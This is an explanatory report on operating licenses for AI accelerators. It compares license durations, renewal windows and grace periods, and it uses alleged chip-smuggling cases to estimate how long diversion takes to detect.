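# Choosing License Duration and Grace Periods for AI Accelerators

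## How an operating license controls an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the large amounts of arithmetic, mostly matrix multiplication, used to train and run AI models. An operating license is a digitally signed message that lets one specific accelerator run for a limited time or a limited amount of use. When the license runs out, the chip stops until its owner obtains a new license. Engineers, policy researchers and at least one member of the US Congress have proposed such licenses to make smuggled chips worthless to whoever ends up with them. The published designs mostly leave open how long each license should last.

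Governments care where accelerators go because the most capable AI systems need so many of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for training. It adds that people can copy data and algorithms and share them worldwide, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. The United States and its allies want to keep advanced AI chips out of adversaries' military and surveillance programs, and in October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of these chips to China.

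To send a restricted chip abroad, a seller needs an export license, which is a government's legal permission to ship goods. The license has no effect on the chip itself, and an approved chip may not ship. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, and that none had shipped as of that month. Chips can also be moved by smuggling, resale or theft to a place or user that their seller or government did not authorize, which is called diversion. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, and the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, its export blacklist, on 23 November 2026. The company says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's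 *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Export controls depend on someone being able to check where a chip is and who uses it after the sale. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls provide no way to do this. An operating license would give a government some control over the chip after it ships.

### Three things that share the word "license"

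O'Gara and colleagues distinguish an operating license, which the chip reads, from an export license, which officials and exporters read. A chip can need one without the other. A country could require operating licenses for chips that are never exported, and today's export licenses cover chips that don't need an operating license.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an influential early proposal from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a security module on each data center accelerator. To keep working, the chip would need a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. As a first step, CNAS suggests adding an early version of the module to chips bound for countries where diversion is likely, and linking the operating license to the terms of the export license. If the buyer broke those terms, the key would not be renewed. CNAS also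 calls for a way to track who owns data center chips and, where necessary, inspections to check for tampering.

CNAS compares the renewed key to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, and the mechanisms are similar. O'Gara and colleagues cite a hardware example, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. But a software vendor sells licenses to make money, and a customer who loses one can often switch to another program. An operating license controls the whole chip, and the party that signs it may refuse a customer who has paid in full, because the chip is in the wrong country or missing from its rack.

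The issuer is the regulator, chipmaker or joint body that signs operating licenses and can decline to renew them. Proposals differ on who it should be. CNAS allows for either the manufacturer or a regulator, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the job to a national regulator or a treaty body. The engineer James Petrie would keep the decision away from chipmakers because they have a commercial reason to avoid the bad publicity of refusing customers. Their existing servers could still deliver licenses signed by a regulator.

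### Petrie's design, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, aimed to describe the simplest licensing mechanism that might work. It needs no new hardware if the chip already has certain common security features. An update to the chip's firmware, the low-level software it loads at startup, would install the mechanism, possibly on chips that customers already own.

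The license is a small file with three entries: the device ID of the one chip it applies to, a license ID that works as a serial number, and a usage allowance. Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work, because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them. His sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, an illustrative figure that is not Petrie's, it would last a little under eight days of continuous running.

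A digital signature protects the file. The issuer signs the file with a secret private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Any edit to the file, such as increasing the allowance, invalidates the signature.

Once the chip has started and confirmed that its firmware is genuine, it goes through the following cycle:

1. It searches its permanent memory for a valid, unused license. The device ID must match the chip, the license ID must be higher than that of any license already used, the allowance must be a sensible number (not a negative one, for instance), and the signature must match the issuer's public key.
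2. If it finds no such license, it returns an error message with a request for one and performs no computation until a valid license arrives.
3. If it finds one, it records the license ID as used, adds the allowance to an internal meter, and works normally.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

Each test in the first step blocks an easy way to cheat. The signature prevents forgery, the device ID stops an owner from loading one license onto a thousand chips, and the rising license ID stops the owner from reloading the same file onto the same chip forever. An unlicensed chip can also be slowed down instead of halted. O'Gara and colleagues allow for reduced capacity, and Ansari describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its performance.

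For a lawful owner, most of this could run in the background. The owner collects the device IDs, sends them to the regulator by e-mail or through a web portal, and receives signed files in return. The chips themselves need no internet connection, which matters to data centers that keep their machines offline for security. One drawback of the basic design is that a chip loses whatever remains of its license when it loses power.

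A stolen chip works until its licenses run out. A smuggler has to keep applying for new licenses under false pretenses, and if a surprise inspection finds that chips are missing, the regulator can stop issuing licenses for those device IDs. The license file doesn't record where a chip is or who has it, so the mechanism cannot detect diversion. Unless the regulator learns of the diversion in some other way, such as an inspection, it will keep renewing the licenses.

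Licensing also depends on a secure lock. An owner who could replace the firmware, interfere with the meter or steal the issuer's private key could run the chip without the issuer's permission. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only version is open to physical attack, though he thinks such attacks might require expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. If a chip's lock is broken, a one-day license restricts the owner no more than a one-year license does.

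### Why the license has to expire

Leaving chips running and sending an "off" command to any that are stolen or diverted may seem more natural than requiring licenses. Lawful owners would never have to renew anything, and a stolen or diverted chip would stop as soon as it received the command.

A command to turn off a chip works only if it reaches the chip. Someone holding a smuggled chip can disconnect it from the internet and shield it from radio signals, and the license issuer may not know where the chip is. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives this as the reason for building a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless someone keeps telling it to continue. With this design, cutting off the chip's communications makes it stop.

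Petrie's 2025 design is stricter than the firmware version. It spreads thousands of small circuits across the accelerator, each controlling a simple but essential operation. Each circuit generates a random number, and the issuer must sign a license for that number, so an old license can't be reused. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls with every authorized operation. When it reaches zero again, the circuit blocks the essential operation. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

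Expiry has two drawbacks that a working off command would not have. First, it takes effect late, because an issuer that learns of a theft can refuse to sign the next license but cannot recall the current one, so the chip keeps running until its allowance is gone. Second, it can harm people who have done nothing wrong, because a chip stops when its license runs out, whether the issuer refused a new one or a cable broke. Petrie lists a severed connection to the issuer among the threats to his own system. His first remedy is a license that lasts long enough for people to restore contact another way, such as through a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. He also considers a worse case, in which an attacker destroys every copy of the signing keys. Every chip that depended on them would then stop for good, so he wants encrypted backups in several places.

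### Whether any chip works this way today

Probably no AI accelerator on sale at the start of December 2026 depends on a license from a regulator. No public evidence points to one, but this conclusion is an inference from several sources, none of which surveys the whole market.

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI and classified both embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Simpler commercial versions exist, including Intel's, so the classification applies to systems strong enough for a government to rely on.

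In August 2025, Nvidia said that its products contain no backdoors that would allow remote access or control (Taipei Times, 2025). This does not by itself rule out an expiring license, which needs no remote control. The company's later software for monitoring fleets of chips can show where each one is running. But according to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia has no technical means of deactivating a chip found in a forbidden place.

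The law does not require anything like this either. The closest bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, is about locating chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that does not require chipmakers to add a remote shut-off (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). That version calls for a mechanism "that enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip could each provide this verification (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach the bill and other chip measures to the annual defense act.

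Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips in his earlier career as a physicist, told Reuters about a plan for rules that would keep chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. In November 2026, according to Infobae, he announced a bill for the following year that would require licenses to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its own license. Anyone drafting such a law would have to set how long a license lasts or choose who sets it.

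### The choice of duration

A one-day license stops a stolen chip within about a day of the issuer's refusal to renew it. But if the issuer's servers fail for two days, every lawful accelerator under the scheme also stops, unless the chips have spare licenses or extra time. A one-year license makes a two-day failure harmless to nearly everyone, but a chip stolen just after renewal may run for most of a year, which could be long enough for the thief's purpose. Changing the license's duration to reduce one risk therefore increases the other. Petrie says the issuer should grant enough to spare owners needless paperwork while keeping the ability to halt chips in an emergency.

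How much use each license should allow is still unsettled. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, list it among their open research questions. They note that smaller limits mean more frequent renewals, which have both costs and benefits for governance, and they ask which technical and operational constraints should affect the choice.

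Petrie's firmware design limits how short licenses can be. A chip has to record which licenses it has used, and the safest place for that record is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. An existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each license uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years (both numbers are illustrative) needs licenses that average at least about 18 days. Petrie proposes making each license larger. He later estimated that a chip designed with about 2,000 fuses for this purpose could take a new license every day for five years.

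## The time limits inside a license

Suppose an issuer signs a 30-day license for one accelerator on 1 March. The owner can obtain a replacement from 21 March. The license nominally expires on 31 March, but the chip keeps running for another seven days, and if no replacement has arrived by 7 April, it stops. These illustrative dates define four terms:

- The validity period (T) is the time from issue to nominal expiry, here 30 days.
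- The renewal window (L) is the time before expiry during which the owner can obtain a replacement, here ten days.
- The grace period (G) is the time after nominal expiry during which the chip still runs, here seven days.
- The hard stop is the moment the chip's normal operation ends. It comes at T + G after issue, here 37 days, on 7 April.

Someone holding a stolen chip cares mainly about the hard stop. Suppose an inspector finds the chip missing on 5 March, and the issuer decides that day to refuse renewal. The chip can keep running for another 33 days, 26 until the license expires and seven of grace. If the issuer decides on 20 March instead, 18 days remain. A chip's residual life (R) is the time it keeps running after the issuer decides to refuse renewal. For a chip with a single license, R equals T + G minus the age of the license on the day of the decision.

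A short delay in refusing renewal can give a chip much more time before its hard stop. If the chip renews on 21 March, its new license expires on 20 April and its new hard stop is 27 April. A refusal decided on 22 March then leaves 36 days until the hard stop, twice as many as a refusal decided on 20 March.

The renewal window and the grace period exist for lawful owners. An owner who tries to renew when the window opens on 21 March and finds the issuer's servers down has 17 days (L + G) before the chip stops. This is the outage buffer, the shortest issuer outage that can stop a chip that renews as soon as its window opens. An owner who waits until 30 March to apply has only eight days.

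Petrie's licenses have neither a renewal window nor a grace period. A newer design, proposed in *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), does give its licenses an expiry. It puts a 5G radio in the same package as the accelerator, so that a verifier can time the chip's replies to check that it is near an approved site. Each time the chip passes, the verifier sends it a signed "execution lease". The chip halts when its lease expires and resumes when it next passes a check. An earlier system, PowerCATS, erased the chip's key after a failed check. *5G CATS* drops that rule because its time limit for replies rejects about one honest reply in a thousand, so erasure would eventually disable honest chips permanently.

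Whoever deploys the system chooses the length of the lease. If a lease lasts only until the next check, one late reply stops an honest chip. If it lasts for two checks, the extra check acts as a renewal window, and the chip stops only after two late replies in a row. The chance of that is about one in a million if the delays are independent.

### Calendar time, powered-on time and clock cycles

A chip can enforce a calendar date only if it has a clock that keeps correct time while the machine is off and that the owner cannot change. O'Gara and colleagues list such real-time clocks among the components that licensing might need. They want research on how to stop an owner from slowing the clock by changing its surroundings or interfering with its power supply. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also calls for a reliable real-time clock, for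 a separate processor that would monitor an accelerator and enforce rules about its use.

A real-time clock needs continuous power, which is difficult to supply when a chip may spend weeks in a crate. O'Gara and colleagues propose putting a battery inside the chip's protective enclosure to cover reboots, shipping and storage. Devices without batteries can estimate how long they were off from the charge left in a capacitor, but *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems* (2026) describes how such a clock drifts. As the capacitor ages, it discharges faster, so the device overestimates the time that has passed, and the error accumulates. On an accelerator, this error would make licenses expire early.

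A clock that software can set is easier to build, but users can tamper with it more easily. A machine running Nvidia's Virtual GPU Software, for example, cannot obtain a license if its clock differs from the license server's by more than ten minutes. The rule is meant to stop customers from setting their clocks back, but it also blocks customers who have done nothing wrong. Nvidia says a common cause of the error is a machine that failed to adjust for daylight saving time.

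Powered-on time is easier to measure, because the chip has to count only while it has power. An idle chip uses up its license as quickly as a busy one, but an unplugged chip uses none.

Clock cycles behave much like powered-on time, except that the count also depends on how fast the processor's clock ticks:

days of running = cycles allowed ÷ (cycles per second × 86,400)

Petrie gives no clock speed for his sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. It would last about six days, based on 5.8 days at an assumed 2 GHz (2 billion cycles a second) and 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz.

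A holder can make a cycle license last longer by slowing the chip down. An issuer who wants to allow 30 days at 2 GHz would grant about 5.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about 35 days at 1.7 GHz. But the slower chip gets no more work done in total. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proves a similar result for software agents that hold revocable credentials. If a credential allows n operations before the agent must ask for a new one, the agent can perform at most n operations after the authority revokes its rights, however fast it works. With a time limit, a faster agent can do more damage before the credential expires.

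Some proposals count useful work instead of cycles. Petrie's 2025 design counts authorized operations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives each chip a budget of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. A budget that a fully busy chip would exhaust in 10 days lasts 20 days on a chip that is busy half the time. Such a budget suits an issuer who wants to limit the size of a training run, but it is less useful for predicting when a stolen chip will stop.

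Any of these counts must also resist tampering. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption, but he considers them weak against a hostile owner because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Petrie chose to count cycles partly because an accelerator probably has several hardware clocks, and comparing them could expose interference with one. A mismatch between the clocks would have to trigger a penalty, such as losing the remaining allowance.

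A license can also combine a compute budget with an expiry date. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a signed license of this kind, under which the device halts when it reaches either limit. This restricts both how much work a stolen chip can do and how late it can do it. Unlike a compute budget alone, however, the expiry date requires a trustworthy clock.

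For a data center chip that runs continuously at a steady speed, calendar time, powered-on time and cycles are nearly equivalent measures of a license's duration. If the chip is unplugged, only calendar time keeps advancing.

### What happens when the power goes off

Suppose a thief removes the chip with the 30-day license from its rack on 11 March, after ten days of running. The chip spends 40 days in crates and warehouses, and its new holder switches it on in another country on 20 April. How much use remains depends on the meter and on whether its reading survives without power.

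| Meter | Use left on 20 April |
|---|---|
| Calendar time | None, because the hard stop passed on 7 April |
| Powered-on time or cycles, with the reading kept | 27 days (20 of validity and 7 of grace) |
| Powered-on time or cycles, with the allowance lost at power-off | None |

A thief benefits most from a cycle count that survives power-off, because the count does not run down while the chip is in storage or transit. After a year in a warehouse, the chip would still have the same 27 days left.

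Petrie's 2024 design avoids this problem because the chip loses its unused allowance at power-off. To keep the allowance securely through a power-off, the chip would need permanent memory that it can rewrite and its owner cannot. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents while the allowance was full, run the chip for a week, then restore the old contents.

O'Gara and colleagues describe counters that could avoid this problem. They suggest saving the reading to protected flash memory at regular intervals, such as once an hour, because saving it after every operation would be too slow and would wear out the flash. If the power fails between saves, a capacitor would supply enough charge to save the latest reading. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each save, and most of an hour's use would go uncounted every time.

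In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance also restarts at zero, and each license must respond to a random number. The issuer cannot sign the license before that number exists, so the number partly replaces a clock and prevents an owner from saving old licenses for later. In 2024, Petrie had already suggested a request of this kind at every start-up for chips that lack secure memory to record used licenses.

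A chip loses its remaining allowance when it restarts, which burdens lawful owners. A chip that restarts the day after receiving a 30-day license loses 29 days of it. For one variant of his 2025 circuit, Petrie assumes monthly licenses and allows for roughly 100 over five years. Regular monthly renewals would use 60, leaving about 40 for restarts, or eight a year.

Chips also lose their remaining allowance when they restart, so a long renewal window or grace period does not help if a data center loses power while the issuer is unreachable. Unless the chips hold spare licenses, they stay off until the issuer can sign new ones.

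### Which diverted chips the duration still affects

If a chip loses its allowance when it powers off, shortening its license does little against ordinary smuggling. A chip unplugged for shipping arrives with no allowance and needs a new license before it can do any work, whether the old license was for a day or a year. The license duration T makes no difference as long as the issuer refuses to sign a new license and the chip carries no spare ones.

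The license duration matters much more when the chips are misused without being moved. For example, a data center might rent its accelerators to a customer whom the export rules exclude. The chips stay plugged in, so they keep their allowance, and after a refusal they run until their hard stop.

T also matters when the new holder of a chip can still obtain renewals. A smuggler with a front company could forward the random number from a chip in a forbidden country and receive a valid license, because the number shows that the request is fresh but not where the chip is. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a recent US indictment that alleges the use of false end-user paperwork to export servers, and an exporter willing to falsify that paperwork would probably falsify a license application too. By the time the issuer discovers the deception, the chip is running on a new allowance, and T determines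 how long it can continue.

Calendar licenses are different because a battery-backed clock can keep them valid through a power cut. If the chip in the example leaves its rack on 11 March and arrives five days later, it still has 22 days until its hard stop. A shorter license or a slower journey would leave the thief less time to use it. If the license instead used a meter that resets at power-off, a thief might try to keep the license valid by running the server on battery power during the trip, which would be easier for one server than for a warehouse full of them.

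### Stored licenses

A chip can also travel with licenses that it has not used yet. Petrie's 2024 design would ideally let a chip store several, so that it can move to the next one without interrupting its work. Suppose a chip holds k unused licenses in addition to its current one, and each lasts for T. If the issuer refuses every further request, the chip can finish its current license and then work through the stored ones. Its effective duration is therefore up to

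T + kT = (k + 1)T

plus any grace period at the end. With seven-day licenses and three in storage, this comes to 28 days. The issuer may think of its scheme as weekly, but a refusal can take four weeks to stop the chip.

Unplugging the chip destroys only the allowance in use, so after shipping, the new holder still has kT of licensed time, or 21 days in this example. If the three stored files were Petrie's 10<sup>15</sup>-cycle licenses, they would last about 17 days at 2 GHz or 20 days at 1.7 GHz.

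The formula applies to licenses that run one after another. Cycle licenses do this automatically, because the chip starts the next license only when the previous one is used up. Calendar licenses do so only if the issuer gives them consecutive dates, since four licenses that all expire on 31 March last no longer than one.

Petrie's 2025 design prevents an owner from saving old license files, but a chip that stays on could still accumulate allowance. Each license the chip accepts adds to its running total, and Petrie describes no limit on that total. An owner who persuaded the issuer to sign four weekly licenses in one afternoon would have 28 days of use. The issuer can prevent this by limiting how often it signs.

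To prevent stockpiling in the 2024 design, Petrie would have the issuer demand a signed report from the chip, showing that it has used its earlier licenses, before granting more. If the report has to show only that the chip has started its latest license, the owner can immediately obtain one spare, and the effective duration is 2T. To shorten it further, the issuer must use a renewal window, withholding the next license until the current one is nearly exhausted. With a license duration (T) of 30 days and a renewal window (L) of ten, a chip could then hold at most 40 days of running time, not counting any grace period.

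O'Gara and colleagues suggest a different limit, a date after which the chip can no longer activate a stored license. This would stop a smuggler from saving a license indefinitely, but the chip would again need a real-time clock. Limits on storage also disadvantage lawful owners, because in Petrie's 2024 design each spare license lets a chip restart once after a power cut without contacting the issuer.

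## How quickly chips are diverted, resold and found

A diverted chip can keep renewing its operating license until the issuer decides to refuse. The time from diversion to that decision is the detection lag (D). Nobody has measured it, because no regulator is known to issue operating licenses yet. The closest evidence is in records of smuggling investigations, which sometimes show when chips moved, when officials became suspicious and when they acted publicly. Many of these records are accusations that prosecutors have yet to prove.

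### From delivery to export

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) gives the most exact dates. It is a sworn statement by a special agent of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Fox describes a network that allegedly bought Nvidia processors through US front companies and shipped them to China and Hong Kong under false descriptions.

The network ordered one batch of processors and servers, worth about $30.3 million, between 3 March and 7 May 2025, and took delivery between 30 April and 9 May. On 12 May, 3 to 12 days after delivery, an undercover agent at a New Jersey warehouse watched two workers cover the Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. Agents removed the goods the next day, before they left the country. The order and delivery dates are less certain than the rest, because they come from a memo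 that the alleged conspirators wrote while preparing a cover story for BIS.

A smaller consignment, of 85 older A100 processors, left an office in Virginia on 2 June 2025. By the next day it was in a New Jersey warehouse, labeled "contactor controllers" and addressed to a company in Germany. After agents visited the warehouse, the paperwork changed, and by 6 June the processors were booked on an 8 June flight to Taiwan. BIS stopped the shipment before the flight. If each processor had held a 30-day calendar license issued on 2 June, the license would still have had 24 days left on the scheduled flight date, while a one-day license would have expired when the processors were in the warehouse.

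The front companies seem to have taken little effort to set up. One listed a Colorado address that was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. The memo said a second Colorado company could not survive close scrutiny from BIS and suggested building it a simple website. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, on the usual pattern abroad. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of processors to 10,000.

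A false label does not affect an operating license, because the license refers to the device ID inside the chip. But the label makes it harder for the issuer to learn that a chip sold to a company in Colorado is on its way to Hong Kong in a crate labeled as adapters.

Much larger quantities can move in a few weeks. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (US Department of Justice), prosecutors allege that three people sent servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant and says that the people involved deceived it. About $510 million worth of its servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, or $170 million a week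 if the period lasted three weeks. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, or about $77 million a week.

Many of those servers went from assembly in the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that prosecutors describe a "rotating cast" of brokers, and it identifies the unnamed company as OBON of Bangkok. Reuters said in *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this.

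The final buyer can change partway through a deal. Focus Taiwan reports that Taiwanese prosecutors allege a company ordered 130 Nvidia servers by giving a false account of where they would run. The company had received only two when the original buyer could not pay, and an intermediary allegedly referred the company to a buyer in China.

Resale prices matter when choosing a duration, because a chip that will stop working in a month is worth much less to a buyer than one that will run for years. Transformer cites a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, but gives no prices. Fox values the 85 A100s at about $663,000, or $7,800 each, but doesn't say what a Chinese buyer would have paid. Neither source shows how far black-market prices exceed list prices. Fox does report that the network believed the undercover agent had stolen the $30.3 million batch,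 and agreed within about a day of first contact to pay him $1 million, or 3.3% of the batch's value, to get it back.

### When officials became suspicious

The network had been exporting chips for months when agents entered the New Jersey warehouse. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (US Department of Justice) describes exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Agents were investigating by 10 May 2025, when they learned of the pallets in New Jersey, six or seven months after the exports began. Fox does not say when BIS first suspected the network, so it may have been detected sooner.

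On 10 October 2025, a Houston man and his company pleaded guilty, 150 days after agents removed the goods. The department did not make the case public until December, after arresting two more people, who are presumed innocent.

Some evidence was available about two months before agents looked for it. From 12 March 2025, a New York shipping company filed export declarations for "adapter groups" and similar goods and left the export-control classification blank, which Fox calls a known way of concealing what a shipment contains. Agents searched the export database for the company's filings in May.

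In the Super Micro-linked case, the first doubts arose inside the manufacturer. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to Nonproarchive's account of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, but two of the defendants allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. The account does not date the holds. Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, three to four months after the alleged burst of shipments began. The Commerce Department carried out its own check that December, though this does not prove that it already suspected the buyer. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026, nearly eleven months after the burst began.

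The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, has taken longer still. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarized in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the joint statement announced no charges.

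The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Without the month the investigation opened, the time from first suspicion to blacklisting can only be narrowed to between 23 and 35 months. Megaspeed says it obeys US export law. The joint statement gives no date for any diversion, so even if the suspicion is correct, the time it took to detect one cannot be calculated.

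The time it takes to detect diversion depends on whether it is counted from the start or the end of a scheme. In a California case, the US Department of Justice charged two people in August 2025 over conduct that allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025 through their company, ALX Solutions. The charges came within weeks of the end of the alleged scheme but almost three years after it began. If an issuer relied on public charges to decide when to refuse renewal, a chip that left in the first month could have run for nearly three years before the refusal.

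Transformer reports that Singapore has also charged three men with fraud, reportedly because of evidence that chips had gone from Singapore to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The article gives no dates for the purchases, the exports or the first suspicion.

| Case | Earliest dated movement of chips | Earliest dated sign of suspicion | Public action | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million network | Exports from October 2024 | Investigation under way by 10 May 2025 | Announcement in December 2025 | 6–7 months from export to suspicion; 13–14 to announcement |
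| Super Micro-linked charges (alleged) | Servers sent to China from late April 2025 | Manufacturer's audit in August 2025 | Indictment unsealed 19 March 2026 | 3–4 months from shipment to audit; nearly 11 to indictment |
| ALX Solutions (alleged) | October 2022 | Not given | Charges in August 2025 | 33–34 months from first conduct to charges |
| Megaspeed (no charges) | None established | 2024, month not given | Blacklisting on 23 November 2026 | 23–35 months from suspicion to blacklisting |
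| Singapore fraud case (alleged) | Not given | Not given | Fraud charges | Unknown |

Because the Super Micro-linked purchases began in 2024, some chips may have moved well before the dates in the table. Neither Fox nor the Justice Department says when any chip reached a data center in China, so the time from export to first use is unknown.

### Acting on suspicion or waiting for proof

An issuer can refuse a license without waiting for an indictment, but it must decide how much evidence to require. In the case of the $160 million network, an issuer that had the investigators' information could have refused renewal in mid-May 2025. Waiting for the guilty pleas would have added 150 days. Shortening a license from 90 days to one day saves at most 89 days, so waiting for the pleas would have mattered more in this case than the license's duration.

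Megaspeed is a harder case because the suspicion remains unproven. If the issuer had refused its licenses in 2024, the company's lawful customers would have lost their computing power over accusations that had led to no charges two years later. Waiting for the blacklisting would have meant renewing the licenses of any diverted chips throughout the investigation.

The date would also have depended on who issued the licenses. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department, which had started the investigation, did not blacklist the company until November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted it blacklisted for months, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The department had added nobody to the blacklist since October 2025, according to The Korea Times'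 *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). If a regulator had taken as long to act on operating licenses, the chips would have kept running for 17 months after Nvidia had seen enough to stop selling.

Nvidia's decision applied to future sales, and it may not have stopped even those. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips afterward, according to RedState, a partisan outlet. He asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The U.S. blacklisting, which includes Speedmatrix, requires exporters to seek a license that the government will deny by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). McGuire argues that it still leaves a gap for chips made outside the United States, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen*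 (2026). An operating license could apply to chips Megaspeed had already installed, whichever subsidiary had bought them, if the issuer knew their device IDs.

Investigators may also want an issuer to keep renewing licenses. After agents removed the New Jersey goods on 13 May 2025, the network believed for two weeks that a thief had them. During that time the undercover agent negotiated the payment, and the network sent employees of a Virginia company to inspect the goods, which gave investigators more names. Refusing licenses for those processors could have revealed the government's interest. An issuer that knows enough to refuse might therefore keep renewing at investigators' request, and D would then include that delay.

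Governments can also be slow to share information with each other. RedState reports that Singapore held the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive for eight months while it sought American help in tracing server shipments. Two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington.

### Inspectors and fake servers

The US government cannot visit most of the places where exported chips run. In 2025, BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It adds that officials have historically checked how buyers use less than 1% of exported goods. One visit to a large data center can cover thousands of chips, so officials do better to choose sites based on evidence than at random.

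An inspection also has to establish that the chips are real. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants in the Super Micro-linked case filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. Before the Commerce Department's check in December 2025, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The defendants also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An issuer that accepted an inspector's list of serial numbers as proof would have kept renewing licenses for chips that were no longer there.

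Checking a buyer's electricity supply may reveal smuggling earlier than checking the chips' serial numbers. Prosecutors in the Super Micro-linked case say that false lease agreements made the Southeast Asian company appear to have enough data center space for its purchases. In the Taiwanese case, the company that was supposed to house the 130 servers allegedly lacked the power and bandwidth to run them. An issuer could compare a buyer's orders with its electricity supply before signing the first operating license. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, data centers there will have to disclose their processor imports and power use, which would make this comparison easier.

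Chipmakers can also inspect customers' sites themselves. Nvidia now says it will do so after delivery and will require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

### The export rule of November 2026

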